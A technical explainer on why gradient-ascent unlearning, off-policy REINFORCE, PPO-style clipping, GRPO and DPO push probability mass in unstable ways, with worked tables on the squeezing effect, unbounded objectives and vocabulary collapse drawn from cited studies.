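Developers who want a model to forget a text often use *gradient ascent*, which reverses the direction of ordinary training updates so that the text's surprisal rises. This in effect maximises the forward KL from the *forget set*, the texts the model should forget, which has no finite maximum. The method is popular partly because it only requires adding a minus sign to existing training code.

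Joel Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). They stopped training once a model could recall the target text no better than text it had never seen. A stopping rule is necessary because the updates do not shrink once the model has forgotten the text.

### One update at a time

Suppose a private biography contains the words "his mother was a florist". After "his mother was a", the model gives "florist" a probability of 0.90, "gardener" 0.06, "teacher" 0.03 and "purple" 0.01. One step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the logits as follows:

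- The logit of the target, "florist", falls by η(1 − p), where p is its current probability.
- The logit of every other word rises by η times that word's own probability.

The table applies this rule repeatedly with η = 1, adjusting the logits directly instead of through a network's weights.

| Step | Logit of "florist" | Push on it, 1 − p | "florist" | "gardener" | "teacher" | "purple" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
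| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −1.65 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 10 | −3.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 12 | −4.92 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 15 | −7.92 | 1.000 | 0.000006 | 0.9986 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | −12.92 | 1.000 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.99999 | 0.000008 | 0.000001 |

Little changes at first, because the model is nearly certain of "florist". The gradient on the word's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word, and this starts at only 0.1. It grows as p falls. In ordinary training, 1 − p shrinks as the model learns the text, so training slows down by itself.

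By step 12 the model has effectively forgotten "florist", but the word's logit keeps falling by one unit per step, while the logit of "gardener" rises by almost as much. The surprisal of "florist" therefore grows by about 2 nats per step, from 6.2 at step 12 to 22.1 at step 20, although a user could hardly tell the models at those two steps apart. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same push of 1 − p and conclude that gradient ascent has no stationary point, which is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero and training could settle.

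Reverse KL behaves differently under a softmax. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token j is

p(j) · [log(p(j)/q(j)) − KL(π‖q)],

and the factor p(j) shrinks the push on a token that has almost disappeared. The next table returns to the yes/no model, whose original probability of "yes" was 0.9. It compares the downward push on the logit of "yes" when the developer maximises forward KL from a text that says "yes" with the push when the developer maximises reverse KL from the original model.

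| Remaining probability of "yes" | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0091 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.000016 |

Both objectives drive the model towards "always no". With reverse KL, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches that point, so the logits nearly stop moving. This limits how much further damage each step can do, although "always no" is still not a good solution.

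### Where the probability goes

If the only change were the fall in the target's logit, the other words would share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. But their own logits also rise, and the likeliest word's rises most. For a small step, the log-probability of another word j changes by

η · [p(j) + p(target) − Σ p²],

where the sum runs over all words, including the target. At step 0 the sum is 0.815, which is less than the target's 0.90, so all three other words gain. By step 9 the target has fallen to 0.22, and a word now needs a probability above 0.24 to gain anything. Only "gardener" has that much. "Teacher", which had climbed to 0.12, begins to lose probability even though no update has ever targeted it.

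Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For logistic regression, they prove that a step of gradient ascent always lowers the target's probability and always raises that of the most likely other outcome. They say that, among the remaining outcomes, likely ones usually gain and unlikely ones usually lose, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked or the target is already improbable. The formula above shows why it is stronger in these cases. Once p(target) is close to zero, every word whose probability is below Σ p² loses probability, and in a peaked distribution that means every word but one.

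The effect also occurs outside unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists unlearning alongside preference training and reinforcement learning as settings where developers apply negative gradients. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that in models that handle both images and text, squeezing likewise occurs when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for squeezing during unlearning itself. They made Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, unlearn a tenth of TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Before unlearning, they generated many alternative answers and sorted them by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the rest. They then tracked each group's log-probability during gradient ascent. At first, the top group became more likely as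 the target answers became less likely. Later, as the updates became more extreme, the top group's likelihood collapsed too.

The early gain matters because it often goes to the same fact in different words. A language model acting as judge rated the likeliest group of answers as closest in meaning to the original ones. In the florist example, "gardener" is wrong but close. If the second most likely continuation had been "flower seller", the model would still have revealed the secret at step 10, though a search for the exact word would have missed it.

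### Repetition and noise

Li and colleagues' model ended up answering a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The benchmark's three scores for remaining knowledge were all 0.00, the best possible result. These scores measure how far the output is from the original answer, and this output is very far from it.

Squeezing explains this kind of output fairly well. If one token has nearly all the probability at position after position, the model will repeat it until something cuts the text off. Other runs produce random-looking tokens instead, which the same arithmetic partly explains.

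Once the target is gone, the model's output depends on the other tokens' initial relative probabilities. "Gardener" started with twice the probability of "teacher" and became dominant within about ten steps. Suppose instead that the target has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 almost equally. Without the target, each has a probability of about 0.0001, so each step raises its logit by only about 0.0001. Even a token twice as likely as the others would need thousands of steps to dominate. Until then, the model samples almost uniformly from the 10,000 tokens.

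*ReLearn* (2025) reports that in a Llama 2 model whose predictions had several likely candidates, suppressing the top token first promoted the runner-up. Continued gradient ascent then suppressed the high-probability tokens in turn and spread probability over random ones. In a Gemma model with a single dominant candidate, there was no runner-up to promote, so probability spread directly over random tokens.

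The florist example, where "gardener" keeps its gains for ever, does not explain the second stage in Llama 2. A real forget set contains thousands of positions with different targets, so a word that gains at one position can be the target at another, and common words are targets many times. A token that never appears in the forget set is never a target, so no update pushes its logit down directly, and every position pushes it up slightly.

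This may be why Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that rare or irrelevant tokens often had the highest logits after gradient-ascent methods. They asked models multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and examined the distribution over the first token of the answer. The entropy of that distribution had also dropped sharply. This is closer to the repetition Li and colleagues reported than to flat noise, and it shows that a low-entropy output need not be one to which the original model gave high probability.

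### How the damage spreads

In a network, no logit has its own dial. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other texts. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of a step taken on context x on the model's predictions in another context x′:

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

G contains the pushes on the logits at x, such as the 1 − p above. K measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits at x also moves those at x′. A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. In the paper's first example, training a small network to classify a handwritten "4" also raises the probability it assigns to 4 for images of 9, because the two digits look alike and K is large between them.

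Gradient ascent affects other texts through the same mechanism, but with the opposite sign. Lowering the probability of "florist" after "his mother was a" will tend to lower it in other biographies too, where it may be correct. In ordinary training, a well-learned text soon stops affecting other texts because G goes to zero. Under gradient ascent, G approaches its full size and stays there, so every further step also changes predictions that depend on the same weights. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence between inputs stays fairly stable during training. That is doubtful when a run is severely damaging the model, so the formula describes the early damage better than the later damage.

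Yin and colleagues recorded such a run with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 400 TOFU question–answer pairs to forget. Within about ten steps of gradient ascent, the loss on the *retain set*, the data on which the model's behaviour should stay intact, had reached the hundreds. If this loss is an average per token, as is usual, it is far worse than guessing, since a model that chose uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. It would mean that the model gave the correct tokens almost no probability.

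The benchmark's utility score fell to 0.000, and the output degenerated into noise. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The rise in the retain loss is therefore stronger evidence of general damage.

The collapse may have been unusually fast because each step used a single example and the model had already been through another unlearning method. At the most uncertain position of each answer, the methods in the comparison had left the correct token with an average probability between 0.8% and 15%. The push there therefore started at 0.85 or more, a level that "florist" took about ten steps to reach. Yin and colleagues present the run as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how long gradient ascent usually takes to destroy a model.

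Despite all this damage, gradient ascent does not delete the text from the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves much of the underlying representation in place. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods more careful than plain gradient ascent by retraining the unlearned models on twenty of the forgotten examples. In every case, the models also recovered a substantial part of the rest of the forgotten material.

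### Stopping early

The oldest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, but there may be only a few steps in which to do so. In the florist table, the probability of "florist" falls from 42% at step 8 to 7% at step 10 and 0.2% at step 12, so it drops fastest just when the developer has to decide whether to stop.

There may also be no good moment to stop within the window. In Li and colleagues' experiment, close paraphrases gained probability first and the general collapse came later. Stopping early can leave the model able to state the fact in other words, while training long enough to suppress the paraphrases risks the collapse.

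Choosing when to stop is harder with many texts, because the model forgets them at different rates. A token that the model still predicts with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one it has already forgotten gets a push of nearly 1. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on the texts the model has already forgotten, and continuing until it forgets the best-remembered text means overshooting on all the others. Li and colleagues describe later methods that reweight the updates to correct this, including NPO, whose push weakens as the target's probability falls.

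### Adding text to retain

The other early remedy trains on the retain set at the same time. *Gradient difference*, or GradDiff, minimises

E_forget[log π(y)] + λ · E_retain[−log π(y)],

where λ sets the weight of the retained text. The second term is ordinary training. It cannot fall below zero, but the first can fall without limit, so a model flexible enough to treat the two sets separately can lower the total for ever. Adding the retain term does not give the objective a minimum.

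It also permits a trade-off that the developer probably did not intend. Each tenfold cut in the probability of a text to be forgotten lowers the first term by 2.3 nats. With λ = 1, the total then improves even if the loss on retained text rises, provided it rises by less than 2.3 nats.

The gradients lead to the same conclusion. The upward push on the logit of a retained token with probability p is λ(1 − p). This is close to zero while the model still predicts the token well, so the retain term has almost no effect until the prediction gets worse. Suppose one direction in the weights lowers the logits of a forgotten and a retained token equally, and the forgotten token's probability is already zero, so the downward push is 1. The pushes balance when λ(1 − p) = 1. With λ = 2, the retained token must first fall to a probability of 0.5, and with λ = 10 to 0.9. With λ = 1 or less, the pushes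 never balance.

Raising λ to protect the retained text can prevent forgetting from starting. At first the model predicts both texts well, so both gradients are small, and multiplying the retain term by ten makes its gradient the larger one in the weights that both texts use. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found the forget term tends to dominate the updates in practice.

Their own TOFU results show that GradDiff reduces utility, measured here by a score that combines performance on retained questions with fluency. Before unlearning, the score was between 0.71 and 0.76 in every case.

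| Share of the data to forget | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Scores drop slightly when the model has to forget 1% of the data and sharply when it has to forget 10%. Forgetting 10% does not have to lower scores that much, since models trained from the start without that data scored 0.71, 0.75 and 0.75.

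The balance is also fragile. Yin and colleagues ran GradDiff on TOFU at the same three sizes, and the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities collapsed. On questions about real authors and world facts, its answers' overlap with the correct ones was at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues' 8B model had kept a utility of 0.55 on the same benchmark. The two scores measure different things, but the wide gap suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the training settings. Yin and colleagues' analysis allows for this. The push on forgotten text stays at full strength, so nothing stops the decline unless the retain term outweighs it, which they assume rather than prove.

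Gu and colleagues found that using GradDiff to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, a chat model, severely damaged it. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.5% to 42.6%, and Li and colleagues report almost the same drop, from 58% to 43%. On open questions about world knowledge, its correct answers fell from 1,591 to 53, and the rate at which it followed instructions fell from 99% to zero. Three related methods also scored exactly 53 and zero, which suggests that all four models were producing equally useless output rather than retaining equal amounts of knowledge. The GradDiff model's MMLU score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had kept some knowledge that it could no longer express in free text.

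Gu and colleagues downloaded these trained models, so the results partly reflect other people's choice of settings. GradDiff did less harm on Llama 3 8B, where correct answers fell from 1,720 to 505 and the model still followed instructions 90% of the time.

They also tested whether the unlearned models could identify questions they could no longer answer. They added a fifth option, "I don't know", to each question about the forgotten material, and models unlearned with several gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. Then they replaced the option's text with "I like the weather in California". On Llama 3 8B, a model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the weather sentence 71.1%. The GradDiff model almost never chose either, at 0.9% and 0.8%. The original model, by contrast, chose "I don't know" 12.1% of the time and the weather sentence 2.4%.

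When Gu and colleagues shuffled the position of the extra option, the GradDiff model chose it 19.7% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 17.9% when it was about the weather, both near the 20% expected by chance. A model that always picked the same letter would give about the same result. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal features for the forgotten material but leaves its general abilities almost intact, had similar scores of 18.3% and 15.5%, so the shuffled test does not single out gradient ascent.

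## Negative examples in reinforcement learning and preference training

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of particular texts. For example, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and the update makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. If the wrong solutions come from an earlier version of the model, lowering their probability amounts to gradient ascent on the loss over a fixed set of texts, and the objective again has no maximum.

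### The divergence inside REINFORCE

The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each sampled output y with reward R(y), it moves the weights in the direction

(R(y) − c) · ∇ log π(y),

where c is a constant called the *baseline*. Outputs with rewards above c become more likely, and outputs with rewards below c become less likely. Developers usually set c near the average reward, which makes the updates less noisy.

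Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from some other distribution, here q. Off-policy training is common because generating text is slow, so developers reuse each batch for several updates. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, worked out what REINFORCE minimises in that case. The average update over q follows the downhill gradient of

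L(π) = −Σ q(y)·(R(y) − c)·log π(y).

Now split the sum into positive rewards, negative rewards and the baseline. Let R⁺ be the sum of q(y)·R(y) over outputs with positive rewards, and let q⁺ be the distribution on those outputs proportional to q(y)·R(y). Define R⁻ and q⁻ in the same way for negative rewards, ignoring the minus sign. Then

L(π) = −R⁺·E_q⁺[log π] + R⁻·E_q⁻[log π] + c·E_q[log π].

As before, each average negative log-likelihood is a forward KL plus a constant, so

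L(π) = constant + R⁺·KL(q⁺‖π) − R⁻·KL(q⁻‖π) − c·KL(q‖π).

The R⁺ term is ordinary imitation of the rewarded outputs. The R⁻ term rewards the policy for its forward KL divergence from the penalised outputs, and this divergence has no upper limit. A positive baseline also rewards the policy for moving away from everything it sampled, including the correct answers, while a negative baseline penalises such movement.

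In total, each output has the coefficient q(y)·(R(y) − c), so the loss has a lower bound only if no sampled output has a reward below c. A developer can break this condition without using any negative rewards. Suppose a model knows one correct solution, which it samples 30% of the time, and one wrong solution, which it samples 70% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With c = 0, REINFORCE simply imitates the correct solution. With c at the average reward of 0.3, the coefficients are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21, and the loss becomes

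L(π) = −0.21·[log π(correct) − log π(wrong)],

which falls without limit as the wrong solution disappears.

The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so each step raises the correct solution's logit by 0.21 and lowers the wrong one's by the same amount, however unlikely the wrong solution has become. As in unlearning, a push that never gets smaller will eventually damage the model's predictions of other texts, which depend on the same weights.

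In this example, using rewards of 1 and −1 without a baseline makes the problem worse. The coefficients are then 0.3 and −0.7. Because they sum to −0.4 rather than zero, the update also raises the logits of texts that the model never sampled, in proportion to their probabilities.

### Why fresh samples hide the problem

Le Roux and colleagues note that on-policy training does not have this fault, because a text that has become unlikely rarely appears in a fresh batch. Suppose a wrong solution had a probability of 0.2 when the model generated the data, and training has since cut that to 0.001. The solution would make up one in a thousand fresh samples but still makes up one in five of the old ones, so the old batch pushes against it 200 times as hard, on average, as a fresh batch would.

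The baseline looks harmless on-policy too, because subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the average update unchanged when the samples come from the policy itself. But this holds only for the first update after sampling. From then on, the baseline term pushes the logit of each output k by

c·(π(k) − q(k)).

A positive baseline c pushes the probability of an output further up if it has risen since sampling, and further down if it has fallen. This amplifies whatever change training has already made, whether or not that change was an improvement.

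Lowering the baseline c can restore the bound, but only by removing the negative examples from the objective. With rewards of 1 and −1, c has to fall to −1, which gives wrong answers a coefficient of zero.

### What multiplies the push on a wrong answer

The other remedies keep the direction of the update, ∇ log π(y), and change the factor that multiplies it. Most of them use the *importance ratio*,

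r = π(y)/q(y),

the output's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it.

**Dropping wrong answers** sets the factor to 0. The loss is then an ordinary imitation loss with a lower bound, and training is stable. But if the model solves a tenth of its problems, nine tenths of the text it generated is discarded, and a problem with no correct sample provides no training signal.

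**Importance sampling** sets the factor to r. In the example above, r is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, which cancels the 200-fold excess. The average update is then the true gradient of the expected reward, and the push fades as the wrong answer disappears. However, r can become very large or very small, because the ratio of a whole text is the product of its token ratios. For a 500-token text, r is 145 if each token has become 1% more likely and 0.0066 if each has become 1% less likely. A single wrong answer with a very large ratio can seriously damage the model.

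**Tapering**, the method of Le Roux and colleagues, clips r to the range from 0 to 1 for wrong answers. Correct answers always keep a factor of 1, so training still reinforces a correct answer at full weight after it has become unlikely, whereas importance sampling would give it almost no weight.

With this factor, a wrong answer contributes R·r to the objective while r is below 1. Since R is negative and r cannot fall below 0, the policy's gain from suppressing the answer is bounded. This bound requires the factor's lower limit to be exactly zero. With a positive floor such as 0.01, the factor stops shrinking once r falls below the floor, the contribution becomes a logarithm of r, and the objective is unbounded again. Le Roux and colleagues prove both the bound and its failure under a positive floor.

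**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. It multiplies the push against a wrong answer by r, the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and the push stops once r falls below 1 − ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, this happens when the answer has lost a fifth of its probability. But PPO's formula takes the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped term, which doesn't cap large ratios for wrong answers, so a ratio of 50 multiplies the push by 50.

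**Dual-clip PPO** closes that gap by setting the factor to zero above a second threshold, such as 3. This protects against large updates from wrong answers that have become much more likely since sampling. It doesn't affect wrong answers whose probability is falling towards zero, which PPO's lower limit already handles.

| Factor on a wrong answer | r = 4 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
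| Off-policy REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropping wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance sampling | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Tapering | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dual-clip PPO, threshold 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For language models, developers usually compute PPO's ratio for each token, while tapering uses the ratio of the whole response. This difference matters when the data get old.

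### Tests on mathematics problems

Le Roux and colleagues compared several of these rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and each method then made one pass over the data. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline and no KL penalty.

REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end the model's outputs were overwhelmingly degenerate and lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the checking program looked for. PPO made little progress, because most of the data soon fell outside its range of 0.8 to 1.2. Tapering reached the highest accuracy and was the only method that made malformed answers much rarer. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it nearly doubled the share of problems that the original model solved at the first attempt.

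Under the default settings, the upper limit on r mattered less than the theory might suggest. Plain importance sampling did as well as tapering, though its gradients grew steadily as the policy moved away from the data. It was protected because only about a third of the examples were wrong and the training code scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the limit on the gradient norm to 100 and made 60% of the examples wrong, plain importance sampling harmed the model, and the share of its outputs with bad reasoning rose from 12% to 31%. Tapering also did worse than before, but still improved on the original model.

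### What wrong answers contribute

Le Roux and colleagues tried leaving out negative examples when training on GSM8K. Training was stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with all the data. Much of the benefit of including wrong answers came from problems that the model had rarely or never solved.

They also varied the balance between the two kinds of example. With rewards of 1 and −1, a share p of correct answers in the data and a baseline c, correct answers have this share of the total weight:

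p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

Accuracy peaked when this share was between 10% and 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and dropped markedly above 50% on GSM8K. The usual baseline, the average reward, is 2p − 1 here and always gives a share of exactly 50%, so for this method it gives wrong answers too little weight. If half the data are correct, a baseline of 0.7 gives a share of 15%.

In another test, Le Roux and colleagues had the model write 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when training on uniformly sampled solutions. The method worked less well in early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to discard.

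Negative rewards also seem good at removing formatting errors. After tapered training, an 8-billion-parameter model that judged other models' solutions gave unparseable verdicts 0.9% of the time, down from 34.2%. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. If these figures count unparseable verdicts as wrong, accuracy on the parseable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so fewer formatting errors explain only part of the gain.

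In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) treat the dominance of wrong answers in training as a cause of instability. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then applies PPO's clip to each token. In their runs, wrong answers supplied most of the tokens and most of the loss, partly because the model wrote longer answers to hard problems. *BAPO* adjusts PPO's clipping thresholds for each batch until correct answers supply at least 40% of the loss.

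The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because their percentages measure different things. The 10% to 20% in the tapering experiments is a share of the weight before it is multiplied by the importance ratio. Suppose correct answers have 15% of that weight and an average ratio of 1, while wrong answers have 85% and an average ratio of 0.1 because training has already made them unlikely. After multiplication, correct answers supply 0.15 of the total 0.235, or 64%. A large number of wrong answers can therefore be useful, as long as each one's influence fades once the model has learned from it.

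### Old batches and sudden collapse

Xi and colleagues varied how long GRPO kept using each batch. On-policy training stayed stable, but with older batches the policy's entropy fell faster, gradients exploded and training sometimes collapsed suddenly.

They then moved PPO's two clipping thresholds separately. Lowering the lower threshold let training keep pushing down tokens from wrong answers after they had lost more than a fifth of their probability, and accuracy fell and entropy collapsed faster. Raising the upper threshold, which lets unlikely tokens from correct answers gain more probability, improved accuracy and slowed the loss of entropy. This fits the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the most likely one.

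Their explanation of the exploding gradients is less convincing. They attribute the explosion to the logarithm of a probability, which goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. But under a softmax, the gradient of that logarithm with respect to any logit is at most 1 in size, and PPO multiplies it by a ratio that also approaches zero. Large ratios, or damage that builds up in the shared weights, seem more likely causes.

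Their remedy helps modestly. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7%, against 64.2% with ordinary GRPO, and their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5%, against 81.7%. The two editions have 60 questions in total, so the larger model's gain is about one question.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates with each batch, instead of the usual four or so. With PPO's standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the clip removed more and more tokens from training, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed midway through training. Before each collapse, the average ratio of tokens in wrong answers dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

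Tian and colleagues prevented training from collapsing by finding the first token in a wrong answer whose ratio had become tiny and ignoring the tokens after it, even those with unremarkable ratios. Ignoring only the tokens with tiny ratios, using thresholds such as 10^−4, did not prevent collapse.

The reason is that GRPO leaves out the ratio of the text before each token. The correct importance weight includes that ratio, because the current policy has to write the earlier text to reach the token. Suppose a wrong solution has 300 tokens and the 40th has a ratio of 10^−5, while all the others have ratios near 1. The push on the 40th token is negligible, so removing it changes almost nothing. The 260 tokens after it still receive a full push, although the current policy would reach that point about 100,000 times less often than the old one did, so training keeps changing the model's weights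 to avoid continuations that the model would almost never write.

Tapering would handle this case without a special rule, because it weights the whole response by the product of its token ratios, here about 10^−5. μ-GRPO, the method Tian and colleagues settled on, is similar but uses a hard cutoff. It keeps the wide clipping range and ignores a wrong response entirely while any of its tokens has a ratio below the threshold. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

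| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to old data, and it cut total training time by a factor of about 1.5 compared with ordinary GRPO. Two cautions apply. The scores are for the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same benchmarks, so they would hide a late collapse. And the masking experiments, which support the explanation, used only Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

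### Preference pairs

Many developers train on pairs of answers instead of numerical rewards. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt and minimises

−log σ(z), with z = β·[log(π(w)/q(w)) − log(π(l)/q(l))],

where q is the model before training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l) with the same factor, β·σ(−z), which shrinks as the margin between the answers grows.

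The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. At the start of training, z is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, if the preferred answer's log-probability then falls by 10 nats and the rejected answer's by 40, z rises to 3 and the loss drops to 0.049, even though the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

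Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. For a small step, and up to a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

- preferred answer: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
- rejected answer: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

Because both answers depend on the same weights, making the rejected answer less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. This happens when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred answer changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer by 2 − 5 = −3.

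Subtracting one change from the other gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so a small step never narrows the gap between the log-probabilities. Jian and colleagues claim the same for the gap between the probabilities, but that does not follow. If the preferred answer falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the rejected one from 0.010 to 0.006, the ratio grows while the difference shrinks from 0.490 to 0.444.

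Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model, showed the predicted pattern. The preferred answers' log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answers' fell throughout. The expression for the preferred answer changed from positive to negative during training.

In another test, they asked the model for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended. But the model's most likely answer, which was in neither group, also gained probability. This again resembles squeezing, though one arithmetic problem and one small model are weak evidence. They propose combining DPO with ordinary training on good answers and adding a penalty whenever the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred one's. If the penalty makes the rejected answer's gradient the shorter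 of the two, a small training step cannot make the preferred answer less likely.

### Vocabulary collapse

According to the squeezing account, the probability that some outputs lose in training should go to outputs the model already favoured. But *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of preference training in which almost all of the lost probability went to a token the model had hardly ever used.

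Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to rank four possible responses to driving situations, using a loss that compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token. After 504 steps, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But one rare token, "textt", had gained 89% of the probability that the rejected responses lost, and 96% of the model's samples were degenerate. Of 17 base models trained this way, 14 collapsed within six times that amount of training, 12 of them onto a single token.

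The cause was a shift in the hidden states, the vectors from which a language model's last layer computes the logits. During training, the hidden states at all positions shifted by nearly the same vector, for preferred and rejected responses alike. In four collapsed models, this shared shift lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. A ranking loss depends only on the margin, so almost nothing limited the shift.

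The shift raises some logits more than others. The token it raises most typically starts 17 to 39 nats behind the model's most likely tokens, and it dominates the output once the shift raises it above them.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation with direct interventions. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

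They also considered a simpler explanation, that the logits had grown too large. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so their overall level could drift during training. To limit this, they penalised log Z, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which rises with that level. The strongest penalty cut log Z from 76.0 to 30.5, but one token still received between 65% and 66% of the lost probability, compared with 74% without the penalty.

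The penalty failed because collapse depends on one token's lead over the others. The shift's largest boost to any logit fell from 74.6 to 31.1, still enough to close many of the initial gaps. Li and colleagues call this test supporting evidence, not proof, because the size of a penalty's gradient does not show how much it changed the updates.

Whether the shift becomes harmful seems to depend on how far the loss keeps widening the margin. The factor σ(−z) never reaches zero, but at z = 5 it is about 1% of its starting value. For the main loss in *ECHO*, with β = 0.12, that point comes at a margin of 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 and 182 tokens it reaches that point at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO, a related method that uses per-token averages and no reference model, reaches it at about 2.4 nats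 per token. The table compares the three on general preference data with Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Loss and amount of training | Margin where pushing nearly stops (nats per token) | Lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples | Preferred by judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
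| Per-token ranking with a reference model, tripled | 42 | 89% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 3% | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, tripled | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, tripled | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

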